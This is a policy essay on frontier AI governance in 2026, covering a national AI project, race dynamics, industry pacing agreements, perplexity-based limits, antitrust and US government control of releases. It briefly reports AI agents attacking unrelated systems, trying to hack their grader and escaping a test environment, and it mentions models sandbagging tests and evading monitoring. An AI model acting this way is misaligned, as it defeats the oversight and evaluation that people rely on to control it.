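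Forethought tentatively concludes that merging AI labs into one national project would be bad overall. It expects little gain in safety, because the race with China would probably intensify, while regulation could contain racing at home. It considers the danger from concentrated power large and had seen no plan that would reliably limit that danger. Forethought acknowledges that its conclusion could easily be wrong. It puts the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes control below 10 percent, and someone who thinks that risk is much higher could reasonably accept more concentrated power to reduce it. The conclusion would also change if governments proved unable to secure or regulate several labs.

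### Regulating several projects instead

The government could get many of the benefits of merging the labs without merging them. It could require companies to get a public body's approval before trying to train a significantly more capable model. This would slow all American companies together, so none would fall behind the others by being careful. The government could also provide security for each lab or set strict security standards. It would have a strong motive to do so, and the companies could afford to meet the standards if access to the market depended on it.

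Forethought also proposes ways to stop one company from gaining a decisive strategic advantage: outside oversight, cheap public access to models close to the best, and a requirement that the leader sell some of its models' parameters to rivals. The requirement would cover any model trained with a tenth or less of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) used for the leader's best model. Unlike the six-week wait discussed in the previous section, this rule would not loosen as progress sped up, because it sets a ratio instead of a delay. But each sale would create another copy of a powerful model that could be stolen.

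Some supporters of merging reply that it will happen anyway, because training is becoming too expensive for more than one project. Forethought answers that two projects can survive if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, and that governments can work with labs through contracts, as they do with defence firms. The argument about revenue depends on money that companies have yet to earn. If investors lost confidence, separate labs might need a government rescue, and officials could require a merger in return.

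### A project that only pre-trains

Forethought suggests a compromise that would centralize only part of the work. One national project would pre-train models, which is the first stage of building them, and test them for safety. It would then share models close to the best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access.

In a stricter version, the law would ban the project from every other activity. More than five companies would turn its models into products and check their safety for particular uses. They would compete on price and quality, so the project could not charge monopoly prices or use its profits for lobbying. Since only the project could increase the computing power used in pre-training, no Western lab would have a domestic rival to race at that stage.

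The boundary between the project's work and the companies' is harder to draw than it was in 2024. Labs now get much of their models' ability from further training on tasks, which this plan leaves to the companies. The companies could race each other in this training, and the project couldn't foresee what its models would become. If the project took over this training as well, the companies would have little left to do. Even the strict version lets the project train AI agents for its own research, so it would control the systems most likely to produce recursive self-improvement, regardless of any limits on what it could sell.

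The limits on a national project would matter most once the project was strong enough to ignore them. A company in a competitive market has to sell its models to survive, whereas a national project would share its models only because policy required it. Congress could cut the project's budget, courts could rule against it, and employees could refuse orders. But the executive branch would both run the project and be responsible for enforcing rulings against it, and AI might replace the employees.

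Limits based on ownership would be harder to remove. If the companies kept copies of each model on their own chips, the project could not take those models away, though it could withhold new ones. If the companies also owned some of the data centres that the project needed, they could refuse to run its work. Both checks would have to be in place before the project became powerful, and both would weaken if its internal models moved far ahead of those it shared. This arrangement would also be less secure than keeping everything within a single perimeter, since several companies would hold files worth stealing.

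### The Manhattan Trap

The USCC wanted a national project in order to win a race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind that race also make it self-defeating. They accept two of those assumptions, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage and that states understand this and act rationally to survive, and then describe three dangers of racing.

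The first risk is war. If China believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear deterrent useless, it might attack data centres or chip factories while it still could, like Powell's declining state. The United States could avoid this risk only if China didn't understand the stakes, didn't know how close the project was, or expected to win. The first possibility contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. Secrecy is unlikely because the project would need enormous data centres and a lot of electricity. If China expected to win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Better protection against spies wouldn't solve the problem, because China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't steal the technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

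The other dangers remain even if the United States wins. An AI able to defeat every army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. It could give one state a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. If its makers kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

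### Testing the assumptions

AI would give a country a decisive advantage only if it improved too quickly for followers to respond and could also defeat nuclear deterrence. Neither has happened, and the twofold acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic is far from enough to show that the first will. If progress is gradual, a pre-emptive attack is less likely, but there is also less reason to race. A country's advantage may then depend more on how widely it uses AI. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) warns that China could build such an advantage in manufacturing even if the United States succeeded in restricting China's access to training chips.

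An advantage between these cases, such as several years of better cyberweapons, would be valuable but not decisive. It could justify a national project without giving China enough reason to start a war. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, so their argument does not rule out a more modest project.

The assumption that states are informed and want only to survive is weaker. Katzke and Futerman reason that if China hasn't recognized the importance of superintelligence, the United States has no need to race. But American leaders might race because they expect China to recognize it later, or because they want to dominate. The paper itself quotes Amodei's call for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority". People within a state also have different interests. A president who expected to control the project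 might see the concentration of power at home as a benefit.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. They illustrate it with these payoffs to one state:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

(The paper's own table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, but its text requires the values shown here.)

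If p is the probability that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better when p exceeds 1/9, or about 11 percent. This threshold is low because the payoff of 2 for racing alone assumes that victory is nearly as bad as a mutual race. A government that valued victory at 9 would need to be more than 50 percent confident that the other state would hold back. If it valued victory above 10, it would race whatever the other state did, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

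In another, less encouraging example from the paper, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad, so it builds. An agreement would change that decision only if it made the United States more than 90 percent confident that China won't build superintelligence. Adding the risks of war and domestic tyranny would lower the confidence required. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The disagreement is largely about how governments judge their chances of winning safely.

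Katzke and Futerman think states could verify that their rivals were not building superintelligence, because such a project would need the largest data centres and would look different from civilian AI. They concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make the data centres harder to identify. A bigger problem is that the companies that sell AI to the public also use it to speed up their research on stronger models, so an inspector could not easily tell a race to superintelligence from ordinary business. A country that wanted to prove it had no national superintelligence project would have to open its commercial labs to inspection too.

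## Companies agreeing to slow down together

Frontier labs could also stay separate but agree to slow the growth of frontier capability so that safety work and institutions can keep up. Supporters call this pacing. Unlike a national project, it would keep the labs as rivals, and it would ease the pressure on them to cut corners. But antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, because such agreements harm customers.

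### From the July statement to the September essay

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI differed over who should decide to slow down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic thought the world should have the option of slowing or briefly pausing AI development, and planned to help build systems that would make a pause credible. OpenAI said democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules.

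By July, senior people at both companies had signed the same statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,171 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies, included Amodei, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask their own employers to slow down. They wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, John Schulman of the lab Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

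*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons to act. First, AI's growing part in AI research had made progress drastically faster since about that summer. Second, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought that an extra year or two of study could now greatly reduce the risk, and that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

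Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each lab would admit embedded evaluators. These are outside inspectors who work inside the company with access like an employee's, as supervisors do at some banks. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented such an agreement. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

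Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said within a day that OpenAI would do the same. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic offered its evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. By November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators, and a White House accord with the labs had endorsed similar steps. The safety lab Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI to work towards embedded evaluations.

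### Why companies don't slow down alone

Suppose two equal companies can each slow down or race. The invented numbers below show what each combination of choices is worth to one of them.

| | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Suppose two AI companies each choose whether to race or slow down. If one slows down, the other can win its customers by racing, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3. If one races, the other can at least keep up by racing too, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Each company therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by slowing down together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down doesn't solve it, because a company that trusts its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own.

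Embedded evaluators can make cheating less attractive. Suppose that both companies have promised to slow down, and that evaluators discover a secret racer with probability q, early enough for the other company to start racing too. A company that cheats then gets 4 if it escapes notice but only 1 if it doesn't, or 4 − 3q on average. Keeping the promise is better if q is above one third. The honest company is also safer, since it gets 1 instead of 0 whenever the evaluators catch its rival. With q at 0.8, the table becomes:

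| | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0.8 |
| Race | 1.6 | 1 |

Slowing down is now the best reply to a rival that slows down, though racing is still the best reply to one that races. The companies have moved from a prisoner's dilemma to the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described for states. Each should slow down if it thinks the other is more than 12.5 percent likely to do so. Lawfare quotes one market-leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". A company with the payoffs in this second table would behave the same way.

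An agreement to slow down depends on rivals learning what the evaluators find, but Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence. An evaluator doesn't need to publish a lab's methods, but it must be free to report promptly that the lab has broken the agreement.

A common limit on capability defines what counts as a breach. Without one, an evaluator who sees a large training run can't tell whether the company has broken the agreement. If the limit also carries a fine F, racing is worth 4 − F or 1 − F, so any certain fine above 1 makes slowing down the better choice whatever the other company does. If evaluators catch only a fraction q of breaches, the fine must exceed 1/q, which is 1.25 if they catch four out of five and 10 if they catch one in ten. A limit with neither evaluators nor penalties changes the payoffs in the first table only if companies value their reputations.

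### The November proposals

Pachocki called for such a limit in late November (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made it company policy. They proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, that no lab pass a threshold without showing adequate safeguards, and that the limits loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

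OpenAI argues that labs need shared rules because careful ones otherwise fall behind. In September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a test environment, and it said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Yet in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", so they want to limit competition without ending it.

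Amodei's second essay, published the same day, deals with enforcement. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. To target recursive self-improvement directly, he would also impose a "waiting period", initially of 60 to 90 days, during which no company could use a significantly stronger model to improve the next generation.

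The waiting period could help keep power balanced. Under Cotra's sale rule, a company could use a new model internally during the weeks of testing before outsiders could buy it. Amodei's rule could instead give outsiders access first, if a company sold a model to customers while its own researchers still had to wait to use it for their work. Rivals that bought the model would have to observe the same wait, or they would gain the advantage that its maker had given up.

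### Perplexity as the yardstick

OpenAI suggests basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it was not trained on. A lower perplexity means better predictions. The text is split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

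Labs measure perplexity at the end of pre-training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it remains a useful measure of progress, while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a METR employee, speaking personally, thought it better than compute for that reason.

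Pachocki published OpenAI's scores for several years of models and admitted that they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, such openness can make a race more dangerous. Publishing the scores is worthwhile if it leads to a limit that companies obey, but if talks fail, rivals will still have learned how hard they need to work to compete with OpenAI.

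Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to relying on loss alone because loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the training on tasks that follows pre-training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

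OpenAI's graph supports this objection. Don't Worry About the Vase reads it as showing little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 could therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure by training a model in a way that makes its loss look worse without reducing its abilities. Even when companies report scores honestly, the scores are hard to compare because labs divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. A common limit would need at least a shared, secret set of test passages and a score per character instead of per token.

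Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and evidence that flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents. Lorica notes that Anthropic also warned in its reply that labs could use the time to find better training methods. Kaplan wants to track three things besides loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Companies could game some of these too, for example by training a model to do badly on a capability test, so a limit based on any of them would still need evaluators who can see how a lab trains and uses its models.

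Some of that information is already available. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organizations monitor these figures.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

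Amodei also announced in November that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on stronger models to areas such as alignment. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones.

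Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate a median delay of only 2 to 3 days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though it thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

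Six weeks is how long Anthropic postponed one step in building one model, while 2 to 3 days is how much later dangerous capabilities might arrive as a result. During the delay, its researchers can continue to improve their algorithms, run smaller experiments and train existing models further, with help from the AI they already have. The large run can use what they learn when it starts in January, so the model will arrive later than planned but will probably be better than the one they would have started in November. If the estimate of 2 to 3 days is right, about 94 percent of the delay has no effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic could still lose sales, because customers choose among the models on offer today. The delay also gives the company six weeks to secure its systems before it has a more valuable model to protect.

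The shorter wait of 14 days may matter more, because it would apply to each new model and affect the process by which AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project's median estimates for waiting periods are:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
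| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Each of these estimates is the middle of a wide range. The estimate for 60 to 90 days assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, but Amodei's proposal covers only significantly stronger models. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment and could drop it.

Lifland supports waiting periods but would rather cap the compute that labs spend on AI research. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which American companies can't achieve by themselves. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable.

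### Antitrust law and *Buist v. Anthropic*

Competing AI labs that agree to slow down together could break antitrust law, though a single lab such as Anthropic can legally delay its own model. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it.

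Safety is a weak defence under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the law assumes that competition is good and leaves exceptions to Congress. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduces pollution, and they settled without a trial. Unlike the carmakers' alleged agreement, an AI slowdown would aim to protect the public, but it would also be an agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly.

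On September 18, 2026, four consumers made this argument in a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in federal court in northern California. They accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, says the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, without leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. They also cite Altman's later statement that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. A day after that statement, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, which the plaintiffs cite too. They asked for triple damages and an injunction.

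The consumers don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and after the engineers' case they may not need to. They have a harder time showing that the companies agreed to anything that slowed their products. Companies can share a belief in pacing without agreeing on how fast to go, and letting inspectors into a lab need not delay a model. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI also released the two highest-scoring models so far. If companies agreed to a common capability limit without a legal exemption, future plaintiffs would have a much stronger case.

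Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can discuss some safety questions. Governments would have to permit the discussions but would not have to take part. Lawfare argues that uncertainty about the law already discourages labs from cooperating on safety, even where cooperation might be legal, and that policymakers should offer clearer protection. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can already bring competitors together to make a voluntary agreement for national defence. Companies that keep to an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, but the attorney general must first find that an arrangement less harmful to competition would not achieve the same purpose. Companies can also lawfully ask Congress together for a mandatory limit, which they would then follow as a legal requirement rather than an agreement with rivals.

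A slowdown allowed by an American waiver could still break European Union competition law. Constantin reports that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that the only safe harbour it has since created for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

### Whether a slowdown would protect incumbents

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown because it would protect them. In 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen compared AI regulation to the American ban on alcohol, which both sincere Baptists and profiteering bootleggers had supported. The bootleggers in his comparison were executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to serve the companies it covers.

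An agreement could entrench the leading companies even if everyone who signed it was sincere. If inspections and security cost $200 million a year, they would take up 1 percent of the budget of a company that spends $20 billion, but 40 percent for a start-up that spends $500 million. The leading companies would also learn about one another's plans in safety meetings, and a promise to delay a model could easily become a promise not to compete for a particular group of customers.

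The choice of measure could hurt newcomers too. Under a limit on perplexity, a newcomer good at pre-training but with few reinforcement learning environments would reach the limit with a weaker product than Anthropic, which has thousands of these environments. Incumbents would have more ways to keep improving, even though the agreement would look neutral because every company faced the same limit.

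A slowdown that covered only public releases would be worse for the balance between labs and everyone else. Companies would continue to build and use stronger models internally while customers, courts and rival firms had only older ones. This objection applies less to Anthropic's waiting period and Kaplan's proposed measures, which also cover activity inside the lab.

The main reply to the critics is that uncontrolled competition may not last either. If one company gets far ahead by automating its research, it will dominate its rivals more completely than a cartel could. An agreement to slow down could prevent that by giving followers time to catch up, but only if it slows the leader more than the followers.

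### Terms that leave room for challengers

If a leader is three months ahead of one rival and nine months ahead of another, and all three stop work for six months, those leads are the same when they start again. If they agree instead that nobody may build anything stronger than the leader's current model for six months, the nearer rival catches up after three months and the other ends only three months behind. A ceiling on capability therefore does more to balance power than a freeze. The leader would still have an advantage if it spent the six months on better training methods, so a ceiling works best with a limit on research, such as Lifland's compute cap. A cap set at a fixed amount of compute would restrict the biggest labs but not small ones, whereas cutting everyone's compute by the same percentage would leave the leader with the most.

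Obligations should also depend on what a company's models can do. A start-up whose models are well below the ceiling would need little inspection. As its models approached the ceiling, a levy on the leading companies could cover the evaluators' costs. A public agency should decide whether a newcomer's safeguards are good enough, because incumbents with a vote could keep challengers out by calling them unsafe.

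Any antitrust exemption should cover only safety thresholds, tests and incidents, and leave prices, customers, hiring and release dates to competition. Published records of the companies' meetings would help outsiders check this. An expiry date would force the companies to justify renewing the agreement, but would also give the strongest ones regular chances to renegotiate it in their favour.

Legal liability should continue too. Amodei argues that a company that complies with AI legislation should still be responsible for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, and that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but warns that liability alone is not enough. With both liability and state laws in place, companies could not use a pact with Washington as protection against injured customers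 or state governments.

The leading labs have the most to lose from a ceiling, because other labs can catch up while it is in place. Labs that have not signed, including those in China, could then go past the ceiling, so American companies would probably accept one only if it ended before those labs caught up. Amodei puts the American lead over them at rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

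## Government control over the companies' models

A government can control AI companies' models without owning the companies or merging them into one project. In 2026 the Trump administration influenced which models American companies could release, punished a company that limited how the military could use its model, and obtained safety promises from six companies. Interventions like these can stop a company from becoming too powerful for anyone to check. But they can also let the president use the companies' AI as he wishes, so that the government and the companies work together when they might have restrained each other.

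### Control over releases

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. President Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. A company can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. The scheme is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that such a scheme could miss dangerous models if companies declined to take part or 30 days proved too short.

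Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). They returned on July 1.

The two sides disagree about whether the danger was real. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic replied that the partner had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and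 other public models shared. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities.

The legal basis was also doubtful. The department did not publish it, but Rozenshtein thinks the department relied on export controls, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The government had never used them to restrict access to an AI model. Customers who use Claude over the internet never receive its parameters, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. An essay in the Harvard Law Review adds that the administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model parameters on the control list.

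OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it released the model on June 26 to only a small group of partners, after telling the government who they were. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch in July.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner's longer article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that no single step created a licence, but that a company that has just seen a rival lose its best models will find it hard to refuse a request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the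 same conclusion on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6. In August the administration finished the voluntary framework but kept it private, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers or whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

The withdrawal is evidence against Cotra's fear that a leading company could become impossible to stop, at least for now. One letter took Anthropic's best models off the market in an evening. But the letter did not apply to Anthropic's American employees, who could keep using models that customers, rivals and foreign governments had lost. This widened the gap between the company and everyone else, as a slowdown that covers only public releases would.

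Early access also gives the executive branch an advantage over the citizens who may need to challenge it. A 30-day head start matters little at today's pace of AI progress, but it would create a large capability gap if progress were ten times faster.

### The Pentagon dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these bans and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

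In late 2025 the department began insisting on a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Amodei gave up most of the other restrictions but kept these two. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. On February 24, 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", meaning a danger to national security, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude as essential to national security.

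Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it, even on work unrelated to defence. The department then designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, which led to two court cases with opposite results.

| | District court in California, August 27 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
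|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against a critic | The government objected to a contract term, not to the company's opinions |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

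The California judge found little evidence for the government's case. An official had set out the entire rationale in a four-page memorandum, warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. But Anthropic can't reach a model once the department has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings are opaque. The day after the formal designation, the same official emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here." The judge ruled that the department could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for its criticism.

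The appeals court took a different view of what Anthropic could do. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's response to the point about installed models, which was that the department can't use AI that remains "trapped in amber". The department will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

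Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because the same law mentions sabotage and malicious functions. Anthropic, by contrast, had stated its restrictions openly. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The majority was right that a lab can change a model's behaviour in ways a buyer might not notice. A secret loyalty would be an extreme case. But every lab shapes its models through training, so on this reasoning every AI supplier could be a risk, and the secretary could choose which ones to exclude. The CCIA, a technology industry association, warns of uncertainty for contractors generally in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

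On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words point to a narrower threat. The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

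### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company as taking part. The companies promised four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits, and supervision by each company's board.

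Large companies check their accounts in much the same way, but the accord's four layers end with the company's own board. A listed company's outside auditor also reports to shareholders, and a public regulator can punish false accounts. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules, so it gives no regulator the power to fine a company that breaks its promises. The White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding.

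Some lab leaders want more oversight. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for frontier AI. It could revise its tests much faster than Congress can revise a law, but its standards would restrain companies only if someone could block models that fail them. Amodei has called for mandatory testing modelled on aviation. In a June essay quoted by Rozenshtein, published days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived, he wrote that the government's power to block dangerous models should come with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

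In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and can publicly criticize the FAA, though it can't make rules. A comparable system for AI would have one public body that could stop a release, a power the accord lacks, and a second that examined how the first had used that power. It would be harder to run, since engineers know far more about what makes an aircraft safe than about what makes a model safe.

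Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the June order already provides the framework for a workable system and that its main fault was leaving participation voluntary. That may be true of the testing, but making the order mandatory as it stands would also give legal force to a classified threshold that one official sets.

### Who should have the last word?

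Supporters of government control point out that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and an army would have reason to worry if it needed a supplier's permission in the middle of a battle. The under secretary who wrote the department's memorandum said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits. Amodei accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. Americans who want to ban mass surveillance by AI can ask Congress to do it.

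This argument assumes that the law keeps up with technology. "All lawful uses" protects citizens only as well as existing law does, and legislators wrote most surveillance law when watching everyone would have required far more people than any agency employed. A company that refuses to supply a system for watching everyone gives Congress time to decide whether it wants one. The argument from elections supports leaving that decision to Congress at least as well as it supports leaving it to a secretary of war.

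The right to refuse is also much weaker than a veto when the government can buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Suppose each supplier would refuse an abusive request with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A government with one supplier would succeed 20 percent of the time, and a government with three would succeed 49 percent of the time, because it needs only one to agree. If fear of punishment lowered each supplier's probability of refusal to 0.5, the government with three suppliers would succeed 88 percent of the time.

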